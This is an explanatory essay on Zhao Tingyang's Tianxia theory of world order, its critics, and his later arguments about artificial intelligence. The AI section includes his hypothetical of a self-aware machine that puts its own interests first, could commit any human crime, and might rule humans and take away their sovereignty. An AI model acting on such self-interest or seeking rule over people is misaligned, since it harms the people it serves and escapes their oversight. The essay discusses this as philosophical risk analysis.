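# Zhao Tingyang on Tianxia and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence

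## Tianxia and the idea that coexistence comes first

Tianxia (天下, "all under heaven") is an ancient Chinese word for the world, and for the political order that a rightful ruler brought to it. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, uses the word for a theory of world order in which the whole world forms one political unit that includes every people. Since about 2018, Zhao has also written on artificial intelligence, drawing on this earlier theory to argue that a self-aware machine could end human existence and that only a worldwide political system could control the danger.

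Zhao published the theory in Chinese papers from 2003 and then in a 2005 book, *The Tianxia System*, his first monograph on the subject according to China Books Review's *All Under Heaven* (2025). A second Chinese book followed in 2016, and the University of California Press published it in English as *All under Heaven* (2021). A shorter English book, *Redefining A Philosophy for World Governance*, came out in 2019.

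### The Zhou model

Tianxia once meant a territory of uncertain extent over which a king held ritual and moral authority. The sinologist Romain Graziani (2026) explains in *Xi Jinping et le problème du Ciel* that a dynasty "obtained" or "lost" Tianxia along with the Mandate of Heaven, the doctrine that Heaven entrusts rule to a virtuous man and takes it back from unworthy descendants. The Zhou chiefs devised this doctrine to justify their victory over the Shang in about 1045 BCE. Lands beyond the king's direct reach acknowledged him by sending tribute. Tianxia thus combined a moral cosmology with the ideal that everyone should be subject to the king. Zhao keeps the idea that Tianxia includes everyone but drops the requirement of subjection.

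Zhao starts from the problem the Zhou faced after defeating the Shang. Zhao (2009), in *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, puts the Zhou at fewer than 70,000 people and the Shang at more than a million, among about 1,000 tribes that differed in culture and even in ethnicity. With allies, a group that small could win a war, but it could not control everyone else by force afterwards. In Zhao's account, the Duke of Zhou and the other leaders responded by creating a political order that the larger peoples would have their own reasons to stay in.

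The design had a centre and many sub-states. The centre settled disputes, controlled shared resources such as rivers and minerals, decided whether a sub-state's government was legitimate, and could send a punitive expedition against one that broke the common law. The sub-states ran their own economies and kept their own customs and values. They owed the centre contributions in proportion to their production, as well as help in disasters and with water control. People could move to any state and work there. The centre kept six divisions of troops, against three for a large sub-state, two for a medium one and one for a small one, so two large sub-states together could match the centre and three could outnumber it. Zhao treats this narrow margin as a merit, because a centre that abused its position faced a revolt that it might lose and that the system's principles would justify.

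The same margin helps to explain how the system ended. The centre could not restrain its most ambitious members, and in 221 BCE the ruler of Qin, one of these members, finished annexing the others and founded an empire. Zhao writes that the system "waned because it was too good to exist". A less kind explanation is that it depended on the consent of its strongest members and could last only as long as they gave it.

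Historians doubt that the Zhou order was ever much like this, but Zhao does not base his theory on the historical record. At a 2019 discussion with philosophers at the Free University of Berlin, published as Zhao, Feger and colleagues, *Berlin debates*, he said that the concept of Tianxia came from the Zhou but the theory was his own invention, and that what exactly happened under the Zhou mattered little to it. He takes his starting point from Zhou thought, which in his reading began with the world, whereas Greek political thought began with the city.

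### Why the world should be the unit of politics

Zhao begins his case for a new Tianxia by claiming that order inside a country depends on order outside it. He quotes Lü Buwei, a minister of the third century BCE: "no state can be safe if the world is in disorder". Yet nobody, he says, is responsible for order outside countries. Governments pursue national interests, and international organisations, which are made up of governments, give them a place to bargain over those interests. He therefore concludes that the world needs an institution of its own, and that political thought should take the world as its largest unit and treat states as parts of it. Until such an institution exists, Zhao calls the Earth a "non-world", because people share the planet but have no shared politics.

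Zhao said in Berlin that he had long trusted Immanuel Kant's plan for perpetual peace, but gave it up because it could work only among states with similar values, religions and political systems. It therefore offered no solution to the "clash of civilizations" that the American political scientist Samuel Huntington predicted.

Zhao states the opening claim too strongly. The 2009 paper calls external order "always the necessary condition" of internal order, yet Switzerland stayed orderly through two world wars fought on its borders. He would do better to claim only that there are some dangers no state can shut out. His later examples are dangers of this kind. In *Tianxia*, an exchange with the French political philosopher Debray, he points to the coronavirus, against which no one is safe unless everyone is. In *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*, the sociologist Sari Hanafi (2024) asked him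 to summarise the theory, and he named climate change, pandemics, financial crises and the risks of technology.

The second step is also overstated. Governments that pursue national interests can still cooperate when those interests overlap, as they did in 1987 when they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The argument supports an authority above states only for dangers that states can't resolve by bargaining. This is much narrower than a world government with power over everything, and it is close to what Zhao now proposes.

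### No outside

Zhao names three "constitutional" concepts for a new Tianxia. The first is the internalisation of the world, which he also calls "no outside" (*wuwai*). The 2009 paper defines it as the "exclusion of nothing and nobody". He means that the system covers all lands and peoples, so no group can harm the rest from a position beyond the common rules. He also means that nobody is by nature incompatible with anybody else, so there are no pagans and no born enemies. Zhao contrasts this with the view of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist for whom politics consisted in telling friends from enemies.

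The paper illustrates this idea with an old story. A man from the state of Jing lost his bow but did not look for it, because another man of Jing would find it. Confucius thought the man should have left out Jing and said only that one man lost a bow and another found it.

Leaving out Jing does not mean abolishing it. Zhao insists that peoples keep their differences, and he has come to prefer "compatibility" to "harmony" as the English translation of *he*. The classical illustration is soup, which nobody could eat if the cook added only water to water. The principle does not rule out force either. Under the Zhou design, a nation could join if it was at peace with the members, and the centre could punish a member that broke the law. This is similar to how a country treats its own criminals, who remain citizens while the police pursue them.

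Zhao distinguishes Tianxia from an empire that covers the known world by giving it three layers: the land, the agreement of peoples' hearts, and a world institution. An emperor who conquers all the land has only the first layer, and rules it for the benefit of one state. Debray suspected that Tianxia would in practice replace an American peace with a Chinese one. Zhao replied that it would have no place for a king because "the system itself is king", and compared it to Switzerland, where the cantons share a coordinating centre whose president some citizens cannot name.

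His position on world government is less settled. The 2009 paper calls the Zhou centre a world government. By 2019 he was rejecting a world state and describing Tianxia as a second layer over the existing states, with a world constitution. This layer would handle global matters such as nuclear weapons and the climate, while each state would decide its own domestic affairs. The historian Peter Zarrow (2025), in a review of *All under Heaven*, finds the same division in the book, where "world sovereignty" limits national sovereignty without replacing it. A layer that can overrule a state on nuclear weapons is still a government for that purpose, and the arrangement looks much like a federation with few federal powers.

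The United Nations includes nearly every country, so its membership has almost no outside. Zhao criticizes it for having no authority above its members, and a superpower can ignore it. He calls it "an agora without a polis", a public square for debate with no city around it to carry out decisions.

### "I do, therefore I am"

Zhao bases his case for accepting such an order on an account of what it is to exist as a human being, which he treats as more basic than politics. He develops this account in opposition to René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher who set out to doubt everything and found that he could not doubt that he was thinking. "I think, therefore I am" makes the thinker certain of his own existence but not of anyone else's. *Stepping out of Monotheistic Religion, but not yet out of Monotheism*, Xiao and Liu's review of Zhao's letters with a French anthropologist,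 describes how Zhao connects this solitary thinker to the person who maximises self-interest in modern economics and the holder of natural rights in modern law.

In *The Ontology of Coexistence*, Zhao (2012) proposes replacing Descartes's *cogito ergo sum* with *facio ergo sum*, "I do, therefore I am". His argument relies on the difference between two Chinese words. *Wu* means a thing, such as a stone, which is what it is whoever is present. *Shi* means something done, such as a promise or a marriage, both of which take at least two people. Zhao holds that human life consists of things done. Whatever I do brings me into relation with people who allow it, help with it or recognise it, and I become "a someone, somewhere" only through those relations. He therefore sums up his whole theory as "coexistence precedes existence".

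Logicians write xRy for "x stands in relation R to y", and they usually assume that x and y exist before the relation. Zhao reverses this order for the human world. In his account, the relation determines what x and y are, as teaching makes one person a teacher and another a pupil. He holds that even goodness depends on a relation, because a person is good only in being good to someone.

Much of this is hard to dispute, since no infant survives alone and nobody has a language, a profession or a reputation without other people. It is weaker as a reply to Descartes, who was asking what he could know for certain, not what he needed in order to live. Zhao also asserts the priority of relations more than he shows it. Promises depend on people as much as people depend on promises, which suggests that neither persons nor relations come first. Their mutual dependence is still enough to support his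 political argument.

### From coexistence to rules of conduct

Luise Müller, a political philosopher at the Berlin discussion, asked whether fair terms of coexistence could follow from the logic of cooperation alone. Zhao replied with a derivation in three steps. Once human beings have the word "no", they can imagine alternatives, and how to exist becomes a question for them. For a being aware of its own existence, to exist means to go on existing and to exist with others. Someone who wants to go on existing among others must then put mutual safety first. According to Zhao, this yields the two remaining constitutional concepts, relational rationality and Confucian improvement.

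Relational rationality means giving priority to reducing mutual hostility over pursuing exclusive gain for oneself. Zhao does not ask for altruism, which he considers too rare to build on, and he keeps individual rationality as a separate and necessary kind of reasoning. In *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?*, he also supports this priority with a thought experiment, the imitation test. Each player in a lawless world looks for the most advantageous strategy and copies whatever works for the others. A hostile strategy works until the other players adopt it and use it against the player who began it, whereas a strategy that puts coexistence first still works when everyone uses it. Zhao regards a strategy as irrational if it defeats itself once everyone adopts it.

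In Berlin he also used arithmetic to compare individual and relational rationality. Individual rationality can lead to a fair division (1+1=2), which he thinks almost never happens, mutual ruin (1−1=0), or one winner taking everything (2+0=2). Relational rationality aims at the deliberately wrong sum 1+1=3. His examples were villagers who built each other's houses and took turns helping with each other's harvests, without pay and without keeping count. Such trust removes most of the effort of dealing with one another, and the extra 1 represents what that trust saves and makes possible.

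### Confucian improvement

Zhao's standard for a good change is Confucian improvement, which he presents as an advance on the economists' standard of Pareto improvement. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. In the interview with Hanafi, Zhao defines Confucian improvement by the condition that "one improves if-and-only-if all others improve".

Suppose that two countries, X and Y, share a river and each has an income of 10. X builds a dam that raises its own income to 14 and leaves Y's at 10. The dam passes the Pareto test because X gains and Y loses nothing, but it fails Zhao's test because Y does not gain too. If X instead sells Y some of the electricity cheaply, their incomes become 13 and 11. The total is still 24, but this arrangement is a Confucian improvement because both countries gain.

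Taken literally, the definition "X improves if and only if Y improves" is also true when neither improves, so a flood that cut both countries to 5 would satisfy it. Zhao clearly means that somebody gains and that everybody else then gains too. As a test of a single change, Confucian improvement is the same as what economists already call a change that leaves everyone strictly better off.

The earlier definition, in the 2009 and 2012 papers, is stricter. It requires that X benefits if Y benefits and loses if Y loses, and that promoting Y's fulfilment is X's dominant strategy, meaning the best course for X whatever Y does. These conditions apply to the rules of the game rather than to a single outcome. A treaty that split all income from the river equally would come close to meeting them, since neither country could then gain from the river alone. This version is the more original of the two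 and much harder to put into practice.

Neither version secures equality. If a master's income rises from 100 to 110 and a slave's from 1 to 1.1, both have improved. Walter Pfannkuche, another of the philosophers in Berlin, used slavery as an objection to the Pareto standard, and the objection applies equally to a test of whether everyone gains. Zhao granted that Confucian improvement cannot guarantee a fully just society or an equal level of well-being, and claimed only that it does better than the rival standards. Confucian improvement can also rule out changes that harm nobody. A cure for a disease found only in X would fail the test unless X found some way to pass part of the benefit to Y.

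The derivation does not quite meet this standard. If I want to survive among others, I have a reason to avoid making enemies, which supports relational rationality. I have much less reason to share every gain, since a rule against harming others or a reliable truce would also keep me safe. To get from safety to shared gains, Zhao needs a further claim, for instance that one-sided gains cause resentment or shift the balance of power until the peace breaks down. That is often true, but it is a claim about how people and states behave and does not follow from the nature of existence.

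### Whether the argument needs a moral premise

The largest step in Zhao's argument is from "human beings exist in relations" to "politics should secure coexistence", and as it stands it is invalid. Enemies also exist in relations, and so do masters and slaves, whose relation makes each of them what he is in exactly Zhao's sense. The fact that people coexist is compatible with any way of treating one another.

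Zhao knows the objection, which goes back to David Hume's point that what is the case does not imply what ought to be. Ralph Weber of the University of Basel put a version of it to him in Berlin. Zhao answered that Hume's rule holds for knowledge and science but not for things people make. Institutions and history come about because people act on their values, so in the human world, in the words of the 2012 paper, "to-be becomes a consequence of ought-to-be". This correctly explains where institutions come from, but not which values people should act on. People also built slavery on purpose, so by this reasoning it would be as well grounded as Tianxia.

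The derivation relies on its second step, that to exist is to go on existing. Zhao calls this almost true by definition, but it is better described as a wish that nearly everyone has. Stating that wish openly makes the argument respectable, because even without a moral premise, people who want to go on existing and are able to destroy one another have reason to put peace before gain.

The imitation test works only among parties who can hurt each other, because it assumes that each player can copy a hostile strategy and use it in return. Zhao remarked in Berlin that morality exists only where everyone is weak, which he called humanity's "ontological luck". If a people is too weak to retaliate, its stronger neighbours have no prudent reason to include it, yet "no outside" requires them to. That requirement needs a moral premise, such as that every people's continued existence matters for its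 own sake. The 2012 paper contains one, since it ranks human obligations above rights and counts unconditional help to others in difficulty as an obligation. In Berlin, however, Zhao described his three constitutional concepts as political and entirely independent of ethical demands. That may be true of relational rationality, but "no outside" does depend on an ethical demand, at least where the powerless are concerned.

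## Objections to Tianxia as a political theory

Much of the criticism of Tianxia concerns who would enforce its rule that the strong must include the weak. Some critics expect China to take that role. Others complain that Zhao has never explained who would govern, or what would happen to a people that wanted to stay out.

### A new hierarchy

The political scientist William Callahan (2008), in *Chinese visions of world order*, argued that Tianxia is "a new hegemony" that updates the hierarchical government of imperial China, rather than a way to take the world beyond hegemony. He expected its main effect to be inside China, where it blurs the difference between nationalism and cosmopolitanism.

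Zhao denies that he wants a world led by China. In 2011 he told The Economist that the Duke of Zhou had needed one predominant state but that none is needed today. He said Tianxia would be a system of equals that nobody is compelled to join. In the Berlin debate that Zhao and colleagues published, he said that one of his aims was to remove hierarchy and central hegemony from the old idea. He added that the theory could just as well have come from Liechtenstein or Brazil, and that no country may own Tianxia.

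Some of Zhao's critics accept that he does not want to revive the old Sinocentric order. Zhang Feng (2010), reviewing two of Zhao's books in *The Tianxia System*, calls it a fundamental misunderstanding to think he does. Zarrow thinks that some of the wider writing on Tianxia is a cover for Chinese expansion but that Zhao's is not, though he thinks Zhao overlooks China's own record of imperialism. Ralph Weber was less sure. He told Zhao in Berlin that the whole design of the book implied that China ought to become the new core, although Zhao never wrote this. Zhao's long reply to Weber did not address that point.

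However, Callahan's charge does not depend on Zhao's motives. A centre that settles disputes and has the largest army ranks above the other members, whoever runs it. *Hegemony in Chinese*, a paper on what Chinese officials and scholars mean by *ba* (hegemony), makes a similar point. One of those scholars, Yan Xuetong, expects China to be a "humane authority" instead of a hegemon, and the paper argues that such visions repeat the hierarchy they criticise in American power.

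Voluntary membership does not prevent hierarchy either. In 2013 the historian Wang Gungwu coined the phrase "American Tianxia" for the order led by the United States, and the sociologist Salvatore Babones developed the idea in a 2017 book. In Babones's account, the United States seldom needs to conquer a country to influence it, because elites elsewhere look to America for recognition. Ambitious people in many countries also want to rise in hierarchies centred on America, so they have a reason to maintain the system. If Babones is right, an order with willing members can still have a clear leader. Zhao's Tianxia could therefore end up centred on its largest member even if he is sincere about equality and consent.

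The historian Xu Jilin avoids the problem by dropping the centre. His "new Tianxia", which David Ownby introduces in MCLC's *Xu Jilin, 'The New Tianxia'*, would be "de-centered and non-hierarchical", and in East Asia it would replace alliances of interest with shared values. This answers Callahan better than Zhao does, but Xu needs another way to settle quarrels and punish members that break the law, which the centre did under the Zhou design. Zhao now describes Tianxia as a network too, yet he keeps a world constitution with authority over nuclear weapons, and somebody has to exercise that authority.

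### Zhao and the Chinese state

The suspicion that Tianxia implies hegemony owes at least as much to the Chinese government's use of the word as to Zhao's. Graziani's October 2026 study describes how the term dropped out of republican and then communist vocabulary, but has returned since the start of the century in intellectual debate and even in official phrasing. He calls the revival opportunistic and tolerant of incoherence. People now use the word to express China's view of itself, the West and the world order it wants. Behind this use he finds a very old conviction that unity is the only condition for order, peace and power. Zhao partly shares this conviction, since he wants one system for the whole world but many cultures within it.

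Xi Jinping has used the classical language himself, telling a 2017 meeting of political parties from around the world that the Chinese had long aspired to "all being one family under heaven". In 2025 he pledged a "more just and equitable world order", free of "power politics". SOAS China Institute's *Rethinking Tianxia and Global Governance in 2025* (2025) contrasts that pledge with the sharp warnings Chinese patrols in the South China Sea issued to Philippine vessels a few weeks later, and concludes that talk of Tianxia can conceal dominance behind the language of harmony. The patrols are good evidence against the government's account of itself, but they count against Zhao only as a warning of how a powerful state could use his vocabulary.

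Zhao and Xi want different institutions. Xi promised in 2025 to strengthen the United Nations, which has no authority above its members. Zhao, in *Debating China's Future*, describes Tianxia as "world control" over common resources and dangers, including energy, water and weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese government that followed Zhao would have to place its own nuclear arsenal under a body above itself, which goes further than Xi's pledges.

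The evidence linking Zhao's theory to official ideology is mostly about vocabulary and timing. Li (2021), in *夢回「天下」，抑或「走出中世紀」*, a review of essays from Taiwan, dates the present wave of Tianxia talk from Zhao's 2005 book and considers it typical of mainland ideology to use the old idea to justify China's rise. Liang Zhiping has examined how the concept helps to merge Xi's version of socialism with the glories of traditional civilisation. Liang discusses Zhao as one of many authors, according to Reading the China Dream's *Liang Zhiping on Tianxia and Ideology* (2020). Some also saw Zhao's influence in the "harmonious society" of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, but when The Economist wrote about Zhao, he had never met Hu.

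Zhao wanted to influence China's future. Zhang quotes him as writing that to "rethink China" meant thinking about its role and responsibilities in the world, and reports that the 2005 book made him a star among Chinese intellectuals. Zhao probably helped make the word *tianxia* respectable again, and officials probably found it useful, but there is much less reason to think that they adopted his design. China Books Review judges that the content of Tianxia matters less to the state than its power to discredit the US-led order.

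### The Tianxia of the historians

The historian Ge Zhaoguang, one of Zhao's best-known Chinese critics, holds that the Tianxia of Chinese history always had an inside and an outside, that it ranked the centre above the periphery and the Chinese above the "barbarians", and that rulers extended it by force. In a lecture at Kyoto University, *Twists and Setbacks in Traditional China's Understanding of the World*, Ge (2024) discussed the occasions for changing China's view of the world.

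Plenty of historical evidence supports the objection that Tianxia placed China above other peoples. Dong Zhongshu, a scholar of the Han dynasty, pictured the world as three rings, with the nation at the centre, the feudal kingdoms around it and the barbarians outside. When a British embassy asked for freer trade in 1793, the Qianlong Emperor refused, saying that China was the foremost nation on Earth and had no interest in foreign goods.

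Zhao answers that such cases come from the wrong period. In *天下体系的一个简要表述*, Zhao (2008) argues that after the Qin and Han dynasties the idea lost its institutional meaning and became merely a political and moral symbol. In Berlin he complained that the American historian John Fairbank had confused Tianxia with the tribute system of much later dynasties. This reply answers the case of the Qianlong Emperor but not that of the Zhou, whose order, as Zhang points out, itself began with a conquest.

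Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan University, made the same point in Berlin. He argued that the Western Zhou, the only period that might count as a real Tianxia, lasted 275 years and left too few records to reconstruct. Rome lasted longer and governed better, he said, and later Chinese rulers used the name of Tianxia for despotism. Zhao replied that the model survived for about 800 years, because even the strongest of the warring states tried to become the new master of Tianxia and never thought of replacing the system. But the states fought over who should be master for five of those centuries, which is poor evidence for a system whose purpose is peace.

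Zhang thinks these objections hardly harm a theory about what ought to be, since Zhao is a philosopher who selects ideas from the past and says openly that nobody has ever realised his ideal. Zhang is right that a norm needs no precedent, just as people don't reject democracy on the grounds that the Athenians kept slaves.

But Zhao also uses Chinese history to argue that Tianxia is achievable. He insists that it is no utopia, and coined the word "contopia" for a shared world that people could bring about. As Zarrow summarises the argument of *All under Heaven*, the culture of China's Central Plain acted as a "whirlpool" that drew in the surrounding peoples for some 3,000 years through its writing, its rituals and the attraction of its way of life. Most of those years fall after 221 BCE, under the later dynasties, so Zhao can't set aside their hierarchy as a departure from Tianxia and also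 count their success in absorbing other peoples as evidence for it. Weber noticed this in Berlin, observing that a concept halfway between "is" and "ought" lets its author advance or retreat as he needs.

The old orders also had a centre that ranked itself above everyone else. Anyone who proposes a new order should be able to say what would stop its centre from doing the same.

### Who would govern

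Zhang regards it as the critical flaw that Zhao gives the world institution priority over everything else, yet describes neither its design nor a way to bring it about in the two books Zhang reviewed. Zhang also doubts the two mechanisms Zhao relies on, imitation and Confucian improvement. Countries may fail to imitate the best strategy because they do not recognise it. Confucian improvement requires them to agree on which common interests outweigh their separate ones, and they often learn only afterwards who gained. Zhao admits that a country's separate interest is sometimes greater than the common one.

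Zhao has since proposed a decision-making procedure he calls "smart democracy". He takes it from Jizi, a statesman who advised the early Zhou to settle doubtful questions by five votes. The ruler, the majority of ministers and the majority of the people had one vote each, and two kinds of divination supplied the other two. If both divinations were unfavorable, a plan failed even with all three human votes in favor. If only one divination was unfavorable, the plan might go ahead at home but not abroad.

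In Zhao's modern version, scholars replace the diviners and the people keep a single vote. The people first choose what they want. A committee of scientists and a committee of humanities scholars then approve or veto the choice based on whether it is feasible.

That division is hard to keep. Suppose voters choose to ban coal within ten years. Scientists can estimate how much electricity would be lost and which regions would go short. But whether to accept that shortage is a value judgment, and a committee that vetoes the ban as unfeasible makes that judgment for everyone else.

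Zhao wants the committees' members to be respected scholars free of government and party control, but he did not explain in Berlin who would appoint them or how anyone could remove them. Stefan Gosepath, a philosopher at the Free University, raised an objection to Confucian rule that also applies to these committees. If people know enough to judge whether their rulers are wise, it is unclear why they should defer to them, but if they do not, they cannot tell good rulers from bad ones.

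Zhao's account of legitimacy is circular. Walter Pfannkuche set it out in Berlin as three steps. A system is legitimate if everyone agrees to it. Since that is impossible, majority agreement might do, but majorities choose badly. The system must therefore express *minxin*, "the people's hearts", which Zhao explains as whatever is good for everyone and so acceptable to everyone. This leads back to the universal agreement already said to be impossible. Zhao conceded the circle and said that probably no philosophical theory can avoid one. In politics, however, the circle creates a practical problem, because if votes do not reveal what is in the people's hearts, some official has to declare it.

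Luise Müller asked whether a central power would have to punish those who refused to cooperate. Zhao replied that stable rules come either from mature custom or from strong authority, and that he trusted neither political authority nor democracy in its present form. He admitted he could offer no strategy for putting the theory into practice. Christian Neuhäuser, another speaker, pointed out that more than two thirds of the world's 200 largest economies are companies and that Tianxia seems to have no place for them. Zhao said he had not studied the question.

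Dissenters would depend on what Zhao calls "prepaid human rights". Everyone receives all human rights at birth, as a kind of advance, and anyone who violates another person's right forfeits the corresponding right. Zhao wants to restore the balance between rights and obligations. He objects to a seven-year sentence for murder because it treats seven years in prison as equal to a life.

Zhao wants to replace unconditional rights with rights that people forfeit by harming others. This is less radical than it sounds, because criminal law already takes some rights away from offenders. The danger is that a government could accuse a critic of harming others and treat his right to speak as already lost, when he needs it to answer the accusation. Zhao could prevent this by naming some rights that nobody can forfeit, beginning with the right to a fair trial, but then he would have to accept some unconditional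 rights.

### Those who refuse to join

A dissenter in one country can hope to move to another. Pfannkuche suggested that a world order should protect minorities in this way, by letting people move freely and letting regions keep different laws. This protection would help with most domestic matters, but not for anyone who objected to the world order itself, because they would have nowhere else to go.

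Zhao holds that Tianxia leaves nobody out, that joining is voluntary, and that the world institution would control nuclear weapons. Suppose a country with nuclear weapons declines to join. If the others leave it alone, the institution does not control that country's weapons. If they force it to comply, membership is not voluntary in the respect that matters most.

Zhao's best reply is that "no outside" concerns how a people is treated and does not oblige it to sign anything. A country that refused would not become an enemy, its interests would still count and it could join later. Zhao's revision of the golden rule supports this reading. The traditional Confucian rule forbids doing to others what you would not want yourself, and Zhao changes it to forbid what *they* would not want. Under this rule, other countries should leave the country's religion, culture and domestic law alone. But the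 rule cannot protect its nuclear weapons, because other countries do not want to live under that threat. For a few dangers of this kind, Zhao would have to give up the claim that there is no compulsion and justify compulsion as states justify quarantine, by the safety of everyone else.

He would also need to limit compulsion to those dangers, and Xu Jilin's essay shows why. Xu writes about peoples on China's periphery, chiefly Tibetans and the Muslims of Xinjiang. In Ownby's summary, Xu thinks the Qing dynasty, which allowed minorities self-rule within limits, managed these relations better than present policy, a mixture of forced integration and forced modernisation. These peoples object to inclusion itself. Zhao uses the whirlpool to explain how peoples came into China, but it does not cover what they may do if they want to be less a part of it. In the subtitle of *The Paradox of Tianxia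 Co-existence*, Joyce Liu asks the related question of where the "surplus" of Tianxia lies.

Robin Celikates of the Free University raised the general difficulty with Zhao in Berlin. People who disagree deeply also disagree about what harmony and the common interest require, so an appeal to harmony can't settle their dispute, and whoever defines the word has already taken a side. Zhao answered that by harmony he means only compatibility, which describes how things can exist together and doesn't depend on any particular culture's values. That definition works for the ingredients of a soup, but the two sides in a dispute over a mosque school disagree about whether the school is compatible with a national curriculum. A world order would need a court in which the weaker side could win.

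## Why Zhao fears self-aware machines and human values in AI

Zhao first set out his case about AI at length in a 2018 essay. Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, lists the essay's near-term worries as a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, estrangement between people, and AI weapons. Zhao has since come to worry about AI's benefits too. He thinks people can at least fight the harm AI does, but "humanity may die of all the good things AI creates" (quoted in Bertrand (2026), *What's left for us after AI?*). If machines supplied every service, people would stop needing one another, and Zhao believes that people exist only through their relations with others.

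His main fear is superintelligence, and he means something narrower by the word than most people who write about it.

### Ability and self-awareness

Zhao expects AI to surpass people at almost everything and does not regard this as a threat. People build machines because each one does its job better than they can. No human can beat Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero at the board game Go, yet Zhao calls it merely an interesting robot. He holds that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, so making such a machine more powerful does not make it more dangerous. A machine with self-awareness and free will could put its own interests first and choose to commit any crime that humans have committed.

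Current computers are Turing machines, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary device that follows a fixed table of rules. Zhao's "super-Turing machine" could reflect on its own rules and rewrite them. He calls the change from the first kind of machine to the second an existential upgrade, meaning a change into a higher kind of being. A technical upgrade only improves what a thing already does. Viruses and fish, he points out, have evolved almost perfect functions without an existential upgrade, so a machine might also improve without limit and remain a machine.

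Zhao developed this view before chatbots became common, and published a book on AI in 2022. He revised it in 2026 and explained his current position that October in an interview, China Military Online's *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？* (2026). Self-awareness, he said, means knowing who one is and having free will. A full "subject" also has creativity, organised knowledge and reflexivity, the ability to question the grounds of any body of knowledge, including its own. He equates reflexivity with the singularity, the point at which AI changes the structure of existence, so no amount of computing power without reflexivity counts as a singularity.

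In the interview, he also softened his earlier view that self-aware AI is a mortal threat. He now thinks it would probably leave humans alive, because without them it would lose its richest source of things to think about and die of boredom. That is a weak guarantee, since a machine could keep just the libraries and a few thousand people. He now mainly fears that humans will lose their standing, living on beside a higher subject without a future of their own. He had raised this danger earlier, arguing that even a kind machine ruler would take away people's sovereignty over their own existence.

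### The analogy with Gödel's theorem

Zhao draws on mathematical logic to argue that an existential upgrade will not happen by itself. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a system of axioms and rules always leaves some true statement unproved if a machine can apply the rules, the system is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and it proves nothing false.

Gödel gave each formula a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He could then write a sentence of arithmetic, G, which amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, G would be false, but the system proves nothing false. So G has no proof, and since that is what G states, G is true.

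Zhao concludes from this that a mathematical system does not reflect on itself unprompted. On its own, he argues, it produces one theorem after another but never a statement about the system as a whole, and Gödel had to force it to refer to itself. The Berggruen Institute's *Zhao Tingyang* (2025), a summary of one of his lectures, similarly describes Gödel's theorem as making mathematics confront its own boundaries. Zhao considers a Turing machine similarly inert. He argues that no algorithm can change the machine's preset rules, so it will not become a super-Turing machine unless scientists build in the ability.

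The theorem does not support this conclusion. Gödel added nothing to the system, because G is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic that the system could already express. A program can write out G mechanically, and computers have checked proofs of the whole theorem since the 1980s. Turing's 1936 paper also described a universal machine that can imitate any machine, including itself, by reading its description. Modern computers store programs in the same memory as data, so a program can read and rewrite its own code.

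Zhao's warning depends on a super-Turing machine being aware of itself, but his argument from logic is about a machine that can examine and change its own rules. Ordinary computers can already do that. Gödel's theorem has no bearing on whether a self-aware machine could arise, because the theorem concerns proof, not awareness.

The phrase "preset rules" also fits current AI badly. Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) reports on a September 2026 essay about "alien minds" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who describes modern AI as something that people grow rather than design. Engineers do not write the rules by which a model speaks or reasons. They set up a network and train it on an enormous quantity of human writing, which adjusts the network's internal connections. They can't explain the result line by line, as they could with older software. The training procedure and the arithmetic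 in the chips are still fixed, as Zhao could reply, but so is the chemistry of neurons, and he does not think that this makes the human mind closed.

### Paradoxes and the last decimal of pi

Zhao also offered practical tests. A Turing machine can work out the ten-thousandth decimal of pi, but he predicted that if asked for the last decimal it would go on calculating forever. It would also get stuck on whether "this sentence is a lie" is true, and on Plato's puzzle that nobody can look for an answer without already knowing it well enough to recognise it. Humans cannot solve strict paradoxes either, as Zhao admits, but they can put a hopeless question aside. He took this as evidence that the human mind is open and the machine's mind is closed.

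Current models do not behave this way. When asked for the last decimal of pi, they answer that there isn't one, and can add that the decimals never end because pi is not a fraction. They can explain why the liar sentence can be neither true nor false, and then stop. Zhao's prediction holds for a program that treats every question as an order to calculate, but people wrote programs without that defect long before chatbots.

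Zhao also thought that machines would struggle with infinity because nobody can inspect infinitely many things. But mathematicians reason about infinity through finite proofs, such as Euclid's short proof that there are infinitely many primes, and a machine that can find or follow such a proof can do the same.

### Whether machines only compute

Zhao expected AI to answer hard mathematical questions eventually, and gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He added that humans had already contributed the thinking on such questions, so the machine would only compute. But no human had proved the hypothesis. The first proof came on 20 November 2026 from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, who found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous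 problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Twelve days later, Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about spaces with infinitely many dimensions. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument, which constructs a counterexample.

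Zhao had explained successes of this kind in the October interview, where he said language models had surprised him by showing how much they could achieve through experience alone. A model compresses its data into the shortest description of their structure, predicts what comes next from correlations, and repeatedly corrects its guesses. Like a person, it learns from each mistake, but it can make a hundred million of them in a day. He thinks that with enough data this process can come arbitrarily close to the certainty of pure reasoning, even though AI cannot carry out strict deduction.

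The first part is a reasonable account of how a machine might search for a proof. But the Riemann proof contradicts the claim about deduction. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows strictly from earlier ones. The model may have found the proof by trial and error, as mathematicians often do, but the proof itself is deductive.

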